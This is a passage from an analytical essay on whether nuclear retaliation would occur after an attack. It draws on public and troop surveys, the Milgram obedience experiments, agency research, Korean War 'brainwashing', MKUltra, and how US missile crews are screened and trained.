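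The officials' reasons for holding back apply much more to starting a nuclear war than to responding to one. A country that has already suffered an all-out attack has less to fear from provoking its enemy, and its reputation would suffer less from striking back than from striking first. The games also provide some evidence against the original claim. Officials who held back because they feared retaliation evidently thought their opponents might retaliate, although an opponent who reasoned by backward induction from Vorobej's preferences would not do so.

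Ludvik, reviewing Pauly's study in *Article Review 120* (2019), pointed out that the historical answer to the question in the study's title is an almost unqualified "no". But while no president since Truman has ordered a nuclear strike, none has faced a nuclear attack. The record therefore shows that presidents have held back from starting a nuclear war, not whether they would hold back from retaliating.

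The players' background and the design of a game may also affect the result. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes two sets of games at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. Both groups were highly educated and had time to think, but they still did not reach the same answer.

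### What the public would support

Surveys can reach far more people than simulations, but the best-known series is about using nuclear weapons first rather than in retaliation. In an early experiment, Press, Sagan and Valentino had groups of about 150 people read an invented news story about terrorists who had stolen nuclear weapons. They expected strong public aversion to using nuclear weapons first, but found very little. "You barely have to put a finger on the scale," one of the researchers told Pacific Standard in *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*.

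In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a study based on an imaginary war with Iran. Respondents chose between continuing a ground war that would kill 20,000 American troops and ending it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. As Scientific American reports, about 56% preferred the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% if it would kill two million. About 59% would have supported a president who ordered either strike.

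Slovic, Peterson and colleagues extended this work in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). In autumn 2024, they surveyed 2,957 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They requested equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Most versions of the article respondents read said that the United States would win the ground war but lose a stated number of troops, from 100 to 40,000. One version instead mentioned only political tensions and public opposition. Respondents then chose between continuing the war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians.

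When the article gave no figure for American deaths, about one respondent in seven chose the nuclear strike. When 40,000 troops were at risk, 50% chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 36% chose the one that would kill two million. Support was lower than in 2017, when 56% supported a strike with fewer troops at risk, though the two studies used different samples. More than a fifth of respondents were willing to kill at least 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers.

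Many of these respondents cared far more about some lives than others, unlike the person the original claim usually assumes. The researchers also measured punitiveness by counting how many of eight attitudes a person endorsed, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who endorsed five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who endorsed none or one. Republicans chose a strike more often than Democrats, but among highly punitive people offered the smaller strike, about 47% of each party chose it. *To ‘use or not to use’ nuclear weapons?* (Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues, 2025) also found that punitive attitudes were related to how people reasoned about the choice. Punitive attitudes are therefore one trait a state could select for in launch officers.

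But the version that mentioned no American deaths gives some support to the original claim. With no troops to save, at most 20% of even the most punitive people chose a nuclear strike. They seem to have cared more about protecting their own side than about punishing the enemy, and retaliation after the country's destruction may protect nobody. This evidence isn't decisive, because the Iran in the story had not killed millions of Americans, and people who had just suffered such an attack would presumably be much angrier.

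The available options also affected support for nuclear use. Among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million, 28% chose it. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. Some respondents who had rejected nuclear use now accepted it because the smaller strike looked better than the larger one. One called it "kind of like a bargain". A president offered a smaller strike alongside a much larger one could be drawn towards launching in the same way.

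Public opinion may influence the politicians who decide whether to retaliate. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises a survey experiment with British parliamentarians and with government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. After a nuclear attack, a president with ten minutes to decide couldn't survey the public, but might expect the survivors to want revenge.

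### What troops say about obeying

A crew member who receives a launch order decides whether to obey, and he may obey without wanting to retaliate. The most relevant recent evidence comes from the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, and Geraldine Santoso described the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025).

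The lab surveyed 818 active-duty American troops between 13 and 30 June 2025. Only 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. The remaining 80% recognised some duty to disobey. When asked to describe unlawful orders in their own words, about a quarter described orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. Just over 40% gave specific examples, most often harming civilians, which 26% mentioned unprompted.

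Many respondents nevertheless said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. The share was 69% among those asked this question first, and 56% among those who first had to think and write about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. A forum post, *The duty to disobey (an order to conduct an unlawful nuclear strike)*, misreports the 56% as the share who would disobey.

Carpenter and Santoso do not say in their article how the lab recruited the troops, how many answered the questions in each order or exactly how the nuclear question was worded. The group sizes affect how reliable the 13-point fall is. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so the fall would be unlikely to be chance. With only 100 in each, the margin would be about 13 points, and the fall might be mostly noise. A related result in the same survey is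 consistent with the fall, though. Willingness to disobey rose by 8 points when the researchers reminded troops that shooting civilians violates international law.

If the fall in stated obedience is real, a few minutes' reflection on the law changed the answers of about one person in eight. This gives the counter-claim some support. But a majority still said they would obey after reflecting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who can't think would fire.

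The table gives a rough calculation of what these answers would mean for a launch if missile officers gave the same answers as the surveyed troops, did as they said, and decided independently. A squadron needs votes from two of its five crews to launch. The last row adds a force in which only one person in twenty would refuse.

| Individuals who would obey | Both officers in a silo crew obey | Squadron can launch | All four on a submarine obey |
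|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 31% | 50% | 10% |
| 69% | 48% | 78% | 23% |
| 95% | 90% | more than 99.9% | 81% |

Even a 10% chance that the crew launches could be enough to deter a cautious attacker. With the earlier figures for survival and for the president's decision, the chance that this one boat retaliates is 4%, which is above that attacker's 1% threshold. A state that wanted much greater certainty would have to raise the share of people who obey, but the silo force could be almost certain to launch even if one officer in twenty refused.

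However, refusals might not be independent. Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found that troops disobey more easily when others do. The four people on a submarine might influence each other this way, but missile crews in separate launch centres would have little chance to do so.

Other surveys suggest that troops might obey an order to launch a nuclear strike even if they think it should be illegal. In summer 2024, the same lab and the polling company YouGov questioned 750 members of the public and 750 active-duty troops and veterans. The Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) gives a margin of error of about 4 points. UMass Amherst reports that 83% of respondents, in both groups, thought it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area. If the same proportion of the troops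 surveyed in 2025 held that view, at least half of those who answered the nuclear question first must have said they would obey the order despite thinking such a strike should be illegal. The comparison is loose, because the 2024 sample included veterans and its question was about what the law should be.

Senior officers claim more freedom to refuse. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience and Resignation?* reports a survey of lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents at American war colleges, most of them in the Army. Just over 87% believed that strategic military officers could, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful order from civilians if it was immoral or unwise. These officers might one day advise a president or pass on his order, but they don't sit in launch centres. Their answers were also about what officers in general may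 do, and an officer who believes in a right to refuse might never use it.

In *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, Oberfield (2026) tested what would encourage service members to disobey unlawful orders. A message in defence of democracy made them more willing to disobey when it came from members of both parties in Congress, but had no effect when it came from military leaders. A missile crew would receive no message from Congress in the minutes after a launch order arrived, so its members would have to rely on whatever they had already decided.

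In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter herself called whether troops would really disobey "a murkier question". Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that people often overestimate their willingness to refuse an order. The survey question also specified that the target was a civilian city, whereas a missile crew couldn't learn from a coded launch order who was going to die. Both points suggest that more crew members would obey than the survey implies. But respondents didn't have to turn a key, and some who expect to obey might find that they can't.

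## What obedience research and conditioning can and cannot produce

Most of the American troops surveyed in 2025 said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a city, but they risked nothing by saying so. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested what ordinary people do when an authority tells them to hurt someone. If many obey without any preparation, a state doesn't need brainwashing to find people who will carry out terrible orders.

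### Milgram's experiment

Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) reported on 40 men aged 20 to 50 who thought they were helping with a memory study at Yale University. Each man met a supposed second volunteer, a 47-year-old accountant working for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the teacher and the accountant the learner. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

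The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and, after each mistake, pressed the next higher switch on a shock machine. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" through "Danger: Severe Shock" to "XXX". The machine was fake and the learner received no shocks, but the teacher had received a real sample shock and, according to Milgram, almost always believed the learner's shocks were real.

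At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after the next shock and then fell silent. The experimenter said that silence counted as a wrong answer. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." The experimenter had no power to enforce them, and he ended the session if the teacher still refused.

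Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts. The other 14 refused to go on, nine of them at the first pounding or one switch later. Nobody who got past 375 volts stopped. Fourteen psychology students who had read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that about 1 person in 100 would reach 450 volts.

Many of the men who obeyed sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some called the experiment senseless while they carried on with it. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead, muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", and then obeyed to the end. A person can judge an order to be wrong and still carry it out, so a state that wants its operators to fire doesn't have to remove their judgement first.

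This would not make retaliation certain, though. If missile officers obeyed at the same 65% rate, a silo squadron would have about a 70% chance of launching, based on the earlier calculation. That would still deter a cautious attacker.

### What made people refuse

Milgram ran many versions of the experiment, with widely varying results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% went to 450 volts. The table shows some of these versions.

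| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 |
| The learner pounded on the wall of the next room (the 1963 experiment) | 26 of 40 |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The teacher held the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and the teacher continued alone | 9 of 40 |
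| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The teacher chose the level of the shocks himself | 1 of 40 |

A launch centre has some of the features that made people obey. The victims are thousands of kilometres away, and the crew will never see or hear them. Scientific American describes a pilot experiment in which the learner gave no sign of distress, and almost every teacher went to 450 volts. A missile officer also contributes only part of what a launch requires, rather like the participant who read out the words, although the officer does turn a key himself.

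Other features of a launch centre resemble conditions that made people refuse in the experiments. The person who gives the launch order is far away, and obedience fell when the experimenter was absent. It fell less when he left recorded instructions, which 15 of 40 teachers followed to the end. A message from a general cancelling the president's order would resemble the version in which two experimenters disagreed. Many crews might stop if the message reached them before they turned their keys, but Blair thought it very unlikely to arrive in time.

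Seeing colleagues refuse would matter mainly on a submarine. In Milgram's test of this effect, participants saw two other people defy the experimenter, but an officer in a launch centre sees only one crewmate, whose refusal would already stop the crew from voting to launch.

The last row of the table applies more to a president than to an operator, because nobody orders a president to launch. When Haslam and colleagues separated the effects of 14 features of the experiments, they found that explicit orders to increase the shocks had the strongest effect. When the experimenter let participants choose the level, only 12% went to the maximum. Milgram's high rates of obedience therefore give no reason to expect that a president would choose to retaliate, though a president would be responding to an attack, while the learner had done nothing to provoke the participants.

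The figures also need some caution. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, so a difference of a few people may be chance. Haslam and colleagues add that many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. Some of those who obeyed may therefore have thought they were harming nobody. Haslam and colleagues also note that recordings show the experimenter often went beyond his four set phrases, so it took more pressure to get participants to the end than Milgram reported.

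In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Burger tested whether people would still obey. To avoid distressing his 70 participants, he stopped at 150 volts, where the learner in one of Milgram's later versions first called out to be released. The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, reports that 70% were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts, 79% continued to the end. If the same held for Burger's, about 55% of all his participants would have reached 450 volts.

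Burger also had some participants first watch one other person refuse, which did not significantly reduce obedience. It may take more than one refuser, or a longer experiment, to produce the drop in obedience that Milgram found.

### Obedience or belief in the project

Milgram described a conflict between the wish not to harm others and a habit of obeying legitimate authority. A rival explanation is that the teachers carried on because they believed in what they were doing. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, called such people engaged followers. (This is the psychologist Alexander Haslam. Nick Haslam led the combined analysis of Milgram's versions.)

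The best evidence against blind obedience in Milgram's experiments is how participants reacted to the experimenter's set phrases. They tended to continue when he said that the experiment required it, which appealed to the value of the research. When he gave them a direct order and said they had no other choice, they typically refused. If participants had been blindly obedient, the direct order should have worked best. But the experimenter only used it on people who had already resisted three times, and they may have been the hardest to persuade whatever he said.

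Haslam and Reicher also asked people to read descriptions of the different versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how far each would make them identify with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience had been higher in the versions where readers expected to identify more with the experimenter. *Shock Treatment*, a later paper in this line of research, acknowledges that these estimates were made long after the experiments, because Milgram had not measured identification.

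Direct tests have given mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) had people do an unpleasant online task modelled on Milgram's. They told some participants the task would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science, expecting people to identify more with neuroscience. The neuroscience group completed more trials in two studies, but a third did not replicate the result.

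If this explanation is right, a missile force would get more from persuading its crews that deterrence is worthwhile than from training them to follow orders blindly. But belief in deterrence might stop motivating a crew once deterrence had failed. Milgram's teachers could think throughout that they were helping science, whereas an officer who joined the missile force to prevent a nuclear war would know he had not prevented it. To keep obeying, he would need to identify with something that had survived the attack, such as his crewmates, his service or what was left of his country.

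Some explanations of Milgram's results would not apply to a missile crew. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, published in 2025, lists several that other psychologists have proposed. One is surprise, because the participants expected to have their own memories tested. A launch officer has had years to think about what he may be ordered to do, which could make him more or less likely to obey. Another explanation is the tendency to continue what one has begun. A participant who has given a 300-volt shock has no obvious reason to object to 315 volts, but an officer goes from harming nobody to helping kill a great many people with one turn of a key.

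### Orders and the sense of agency

If obeying orders makes people feel less responsible for what they do, a long military career might weaken an operator's judgement without anyone intending it. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, looked for this effect in Belgian soldiers, officer cadets and civilians.

Two participants sat facing each other. One could earn a little money by pressing a key that gave the other a painful electric shock, or press a second key that gave no shock. The shocks were real, and the two swapped roles halfway through, so both knew how the shocks felt. In some trials the person at the keys chose freely, and in others the experimenter told him which key to press.

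A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the participant estimated the delay. People usually judge the delay between an action and its result to be shorter when they act voluntarily, so researchers use these estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions. The team also measured how strongly each participant's brain responded to the tone.

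Civilians gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they followed orders, which suggests that being under orders reduced their sense of agency. First-year cadets showed no such difference. In a second study, privates and another group of first-year cadets also showed no difference, but senior cadets with about five years of officer training did show one. The senior cadets' brains also responded strongly to the tone, while the privates' brains responded weakly, whether or not they were under orders.

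Caspar and colleagues concluded that routinely following orders can make free choice feel like obedience, and that training officers to answer for their decisions may reverse this. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The first-year cadets in the first study had only just begun training, so it had had little time to change them. The researchers found no sign that personality explained the results, but they compared different people at different stages rather than following the same people through their careers. Senior cadets also have far more education than privates.

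The researchers scored each person's estimates against his own average, so someone who gave similar estimates in both conditions would tend to score near that average in both. First-year cadets showed no difference between conditions, so they could have felt less agency than civilians when free, as Caspar and colleagues inferred, or kept more of it under orders. An earlier study, *Only giving orders?*, found that orders reduced civilians' sense of agency whatever the status of the person who gave them.

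Almost nobody disobeyed in the 2020 experiments, so they couldn't show whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, changed the instructions to find out. Nobody had refused in trial runs, so they told 53 officer cadets and 56 civilians that they were not obliged to obey. In a brain scanner, participants then did two rounds of the task, each with 80 orders to shock someone and 40 orders not to, randomly mixed.

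The cadets disobeyed less often than the civilians did, but every cadet refused to give a shock at least once, and six refused more than 90% of the time. Cadets whose time estimates indicated a stronger sense of agency refused more often, though this correlation may not mean that a sense of agency causes refusal. Participants' estimates suggested a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed than when they obeyed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people refuse because they feel in control.

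Five of the civilians repeatedly gave shocks when the experimenter had ordered them not to, but none of the cadets did. A missile force wants operators who are ready to act on an order and hold back without one. The cadets showed both qualities and could still refuse orders, though some refused so often that they would have made unreliable operators.

The two studies suggest that states face a trade-off. Training that stresses responsibility might make officers more likely to question a mistaken or illegal order, but also more likely to refuse a valid one. Neither study can show how large either effect would be in a launch centre, where an officer has far more at stake than a few cents and pain in another person's hand.

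### Whether drill made soldiers fire

The best-known evidence that conditioning can make people kill comes from the infantry. According to American Heritage, the American journalist and army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a fifth of the men in any body of American infantry in combat, and often only 15%, had ever fired at an enemy. He sometimes put the figure at 25%. Marshall thought a normal man has an inner resistance to killing and will avoid it if he can. He later reported that more than half of American infantrymen fired in Korea, and according to HistoryNet, he found that the share was often close to 100% in Vietnam.

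Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, attributed the rise in firing rates to conditioning in his 1995 book *On Killing*. Soldiers in the Second World War had practised on round bullseye targets. After the war, the army trained soldiers on man-shaped targets that popped up for a few seconds and fell over when hit. A soldier who hit them quickly might earn a badge or leave, and one who did badly had to repeat the training. Grossman argued that after enough repetition a soldier would shoot at a human figure before his reluctance to kill could stop him.

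This fits the ordinary meaning of conditioning, but historians have good reasons to distrust the figures, which would otherwise be impressive evidence that training can overcome a moral inhibition. Marshall said he had interviewed men from over 600 rifle companies. Spiller (1988), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, calculated from Marshall's own account of how long each interview took that Marshall could not have done so many before the war ended.

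Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan for *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*. Brennan, who had escorted Marshall to some of his group interviews in Korea in 1953, recalled that Marshall took a few cryptic notes and that firing came up only incidentally. A captain who had accompanied Marshall in Europe could not remember him ever asking who had fired. Few of Marshall's notebooks survive, and his papers contain no statistical analyses. Chambers thought Marshall had wanted a dramatic number and that the one he chose was "probably a guess".

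Even an accurate count would not show why men held their fire. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, points out that Marshall saw most companies only once, so he couldn't tell whether the same men failed to fire in every battle. Men may have held their fire because they were afraid, had no target, or had orders not to give away their position. In Canadian records of fighting the same enemy in the same war, most complaints are about soldiers firing too much.

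Jordan (2002) argues that if more men did fire in Korea, the cause was a change in how the army organised its units, not new training methods. Realistic practice probably does make soldiers faster and more accurate. But without a trustworthy figure for how many fired before, nobody can say that it made unwilling men willing to kill.

Marshall and Grossman also made exceptions that cover missile crews. Marshall thought that men who operated a weapon together, such as a machine gun, fired reliably. Grossman wrote that he had found no case of anyone refusing to kill at the greatest distances, where the killer can't see his victims without instruments. If they were right, the resistance that conditioning is supposed to overcome would hardly arise in a launch centre.

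### Prisoners of the Korean War

Brainwashing in the strict sense means replacing a person's judgement by coercion, and none of this training does that. The journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word in 1950 to describe what China's new communist government was doing to its citizens. It caught on during the Korean War, when captured Americans signed peace petitions and made propaganda broadcasts, and several dozen airmen confessed to dropping germ weapons.

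The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners as they came home in 1953 and found nothing mysterious in their captors' methods. The Chinese separated officers from enlisted men and removed anyone who emerged as a leader. They withheld comforting letters and encouraged informers, so that men stopped trusting one another. Prisoners had to attend lectures and criticise themselves in front of a group, and those who cooperated got better food, cigarettes or medicine.

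Schein concluded that these methods had produced much collaboration but very little change of belief. An army study of returned soldiers classed about 15% as collaborators and 5% as active resisters. The remaining 80% had mostly tried to stay out of trouble. A prisoner who signed a petition to get a decent meal had made a sensible choice under pressure, with his judgement intact.

At the end of the Korean War, 21 American prisoners chose to go to China instead of returning home, which many newspapers took as proof of brainwashing. They made up about 0.5 per cent of the Americans who survived captivity, and several had ordinary reasons for staying. Some had informed on other prisoners and feared punishment at home. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, said he wanted to escape racial discrimination. Most of the 21 had left China by the mid-1960s.

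The airmen who confessed withdrew their confessions once they were back under American control. Both times, they said what the government that held power over them wanted to hear. The American government had raised the possibility of prosecuting them, so the retractions alone don't prove that the confessions were false.

In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had gone through what the government called thought reform. Interrogators had kept many of the Westerners in chains and deprived them of sleep, while cellmates accused them day and night. Nearly all the Westerners confessed to something, and some came to believe parts of what they had invented.

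Coercion can distort a person's judgement for a while. A few of the Westerners Lifton studied still sounded like converts when they arrived in Hong Kong. When he traced many of the group three or four years later, most had returned to something close to their earlier views, though often with lasting guilt and confusion. Lifton judged that the programme had largely failed to win Westerners over to communism.

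In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein and his colleagues explained why such changes fade. Pressure first destroys a person's confidence in his old beliefs, and he then takes up new ones from the people around him. The new beliefs last only if the people around him keep confirming them, and released prisoners went home to people who contradicted those beliefs.

### The CIA's search for control

American intelligence officers feared that the communists had discovered how to control minds, and they tried to find a way themselves. The largest of the CIA's programmes, MKUltra, began in 1953. In a memo from an earlier programme, the agency asked whether it could control someone so completely that he would obey against his will, and even against his instinct for self-preservation. The counter-claim is that a state needs roughly this kind of control over its launch crews.

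Researchers working for the CIA tried LSD, hypnosis, electric shocks and isolation, often on people who had not consented. John Marks, who obtained many of the surviving documents, described one of the more successful experiments in *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979). In 1954 Morse Allen, a CIA officer, hypnotised a secretary and told her to shoot a sleeping colleague. She pulled the trigger of a pistol that Allen had secretly left unloaded, and afterwards said she remembered nothing.

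Allen did not think he had found a way to produce assassins. The secretary trusted him and the agency, and she may have sensed that he would not let her kill anyone. He had shown only that a willing young volunteer would do what a legitimate authority told her to do. Milgram found the same thing in New Haven a few years later without using hypnosis.

In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron tried to erase his patients' habits and replace them with new ones. The CIA partly funded his work from 1957. He kept patients asleep with drugs for weeks, gave them intensive electroshock treatment, and played them recorded messages thousands of times. Many permanently lost memories, and some had to relearn basic skills. Cameron never showed that he could install behaviour he chose. Like the drug in Parfit's example, this treatment might have left a missile officer unable to do his job.

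Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran the CIA's MKUltra programme, had concluded by the time he retired in the early 1970s that its drugs and techniques affected people too unpredictably to be of practical use. The CIA destroyed most of the programme's files in 1973, so a secret success is possible, but an agency that had found a dependable method would have had good reason to keep using it.

Unpredictability would be an even bigger problem in a missile force. An interrogator who breaks one prisoner in five still gains something, but a state that wants certain retaliation needs nearly every crew to perform an exact series of steps without warning, perhaps twenty years after training. No study of prisoners or of the CIA's subjects found coerced obedience that lasted that long. By Schein's account, a state could make it last only by keeping its crews among people who constantly confirmed the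 new beliefs. A closed society might manage that, but people who grew up there wanting revenge on the enemy would probably fire without any coercion.

Otherwise the state would have to rely on supervision, as the camps in Korea did, and it would need guards whose own obedience was certain. An all-out attack might also kill those guards or their superiors, and a crew that had obeyed only out of fear of them would then have no reason to launch.

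## How missile crews are chosen, trained and tested

*Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, an account based mainly on information from Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, explains that new US Air Force officers can choose only from careers the service needs to fill. The Air Force therefore doesn't rely on eager volunteers for its missile crews, though it doesn't coerce them as Chinese interrogators coerced their prisoners. Candidates for missile duty need a degree, normal colour vision to read the warning lights, and a Top Secret clearance, which requires a background investigation.

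An officer who had asked to join the missile force would probably have already considered whether he could fire. The Air Force can't assume this about officers it assigns, so it has tried screening them, persuading them, and training them so thoroughly that they act before their doubts can stop them.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

Everyone who controls American nuclear weapons or works directly with them must belong to the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), a system of screening and monitoring. The program covered 12,000 airmen in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) explains that a certifying official, usually a commander, reviews each candidate's security investigation, personnel file and health records, and then interviews the candidate.

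*DOD Instruction 5210.42* (Wellerstein, 2018) lists the Pentagon's criteria, which include emotional stability, "sound judgment" and a "positive attitude" towards nuclear weapons duty. A state that wanted crews without judgement would be unlikely to require sound judgement. But together the criteria favour officers whose judgement has already led them to accept the job.

The monitoring continues for as long as the officer does the job. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), certifying officials must observe members often, and members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. The standards also apply off duty, according to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014). A commander can remove an officer from duty, often temporarily, because of a death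 in the family, bad debts or a medicine that causes drowsiness.

According to Wiese, the program aims to remove both people who might try to launch without an order and people who would be "less likely to turn keys when ordered". It is probably better at removing the first group. Much of the Air Force manual concerns drugs, drinking, debt, crime and mental illness, which may help to predict who would misuse a weapon. These factors are of little use in predicting whether an officer with none of those problems would help to kill a million people if ordered.

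The manual tells commanders to consider a "poor attitude or lack of motivation" and their own loss of confidence in a person's reliability, so an officer who talked about his doubts could lose his certification. The manual says removal is not a punishment, but it ended Harold Hering's career after he asked about the president's sanity. On the blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein called this an interesting comment on what "reliability" means for nuclear weapons personnel. An officer might keep his job by hiding his doubts, as Denis Healey did, but he would have to hide them from colleagues who have a duty to report him.

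### Drill and orders without reasons

Cannon describes two to three months of training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, including 25 to 30 sessions in a launch-centre simulator. In some sessions the trainees report a fault at a missile site, and in others they launch a whole squadron of missiles. They then train for another month or two at their own base, where they must pass a simulator test and brief a commander, who certifies that they are fit for duty.

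Crews return to the simulator every month, and instructors test them on war orders at least as often. When a message arrives by voice, the crew copies it onto a printed template, checks that every part is present and valid, and compares it with the authentication codes. According to the account, the standards required these actions to be "automatic and without any margin for error". The account also includes an old saying among the crews that they would act on a launch message even if the cook brought it down with lunch, as long as it authenticated.

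Former launch officers remember the job as routine and often dull. One of them, John Noonan, wrote in *Wired* in 2011 about long, tedious shifts that some officers spent wrapped in a Snuggie, a blanket with sleeves. Many of Cannon's crews used their free time to study for a master's degree.

This drill is conditioning, and it comes closer to brainwashing, in the loose sense, than anything else the Air Force does with its crews. An officer who has turned a key dozens of times in a simulator may turn a real one before he thinks about the difference. But he also learns to reject a message that fails authentication and to ask for a repeat if part of a message is garbled. Every day the crews also tested the command that stops a missile from launching. The response to a valid order becomes automatic, but the crew still has to establish that the order is valid.

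An officer who did stop to think would have little information to judge by. When Cannon's crews checked a missile's target, they saw a target number, a launch delay and an attack option number from 1 to 2400. They could not tell from the display whether the missile was aimed at a silo or a city.

Crews also don't learn the reason for an order. The message that made Blair and his crewmate strap themselves into their chairs in Montana was part of a worldwide alert in October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Officials in Washington worried that the Soviet Union would send troops and ordered the alert while President Nixon was asleep. The two men got 50 missiles ready to fire without knowing any of this.

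Keeping crews uninformed leaves their judgement intact but denies them the facts they would need to judge a particular order. An officer who would fire at a missile base but not at a city can't tell which one he is being ordered to hit. An officer who would retaliate but never strike first can't tell whether he is retaliating, unless he has some other sign that an attack has happened. Such officers must either trust the people who sent the order or refuse every launch. Selection is supposed to have identified the people who would refuse every launch, so the secrecy makes selection more important.

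### The ethics course

For more than twenty years, the Air Force also gave new missile officers moral arguments for doing the job. Chaplains at Vandenberg taught a session on nuclear ethics during the first week of training. The Santa Barbara Independent reported that it lasted 40 minutes. An Air Force spokesman quoted in *AF suspends 'Jesus loves nukes' training* (2011) confirmed that all new missile officers had to attend, whatever their religious beliefs.

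In July 2011, Truthout's *Jesus Loves Nukes* published details of the 43 slides. The slides used examples such as Abraham, King David and George Washington to address whether a person of faith could fight in a war. They also listed St Augustine's conditions for a just war and included a quotation from Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer and former Nazi Party member, about wanting to surrender his work to people "guided by the Bible".

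According to Brown's *Who Would Jesus Nuke?*, the slides then turned to nuclear weapons and presented the bombing of Hiroshima as terrible but likely to have saved lives overall. The trainees were asked whether they could turn the key and, as a bonus question, whether they would be morally safer in another career, leaving the key to someone else.

Damon Bosetti, a former captain who took the course in 2006, told Truthout that officers then immediately received a three-page document to sign, which he described as a declaration that they had "no moral qualms" about turning the key. In the sentence Truthout quoted from the document, the officer promises only to launch the missiles "if lawfully ordered to do so" by the president or a lawful successor. An officer with qualms could sign that if he expected to overcome them.

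The Air Force withdrew the course within days. Spokesman David Smith said in Truthout's *Air Force Pulls “Jesus Loves Nukes” Ethics Training* that the service would review whether the material "reflected views of modern society". He also said about 150 officers a year had taken the course, which comes to at least 3,000 over twenty years.

The main complaint was about religion. The Military Religious Freedom Foundation, which campaigned against the course, said that 31 officers had asked for its help, 29 of them practising Protestants or Catholics. Smith told the Santa Barbara Independent that the Air Force had received no complaints from people who attended, and that the review would make sure such teaching was religiously neutral. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show that the Air Force had decided its crews didn't need moral reasons.

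Krieger (2011), in *The Indoctrination of Missile Launch Officers*, saw the course as a way to ensure that officers had no moral qualms about following orders. Krieger was president of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. Outside the Beltway's *Air Force Cancels 'Jesus Loves Nukes' Training* reports that a military news site compared the course to the treatment in the film *A Clockwork Orange*. The article itself describes the slides as fairly ordinary teaching about just wars.

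The comparison with *A Clockwork Orange* is poor. In the film, doctors use drugs and repetition to make a violent man physically unable to hurt anyone. The Air Force had a chaplain talk to trainees for 40 minutes and ask them questions to which they could answer no. Krieger answered no to several of them in his article. A trainee who did so would presumably have lost his place, so he was under some pressure, but he could still choose his answer.

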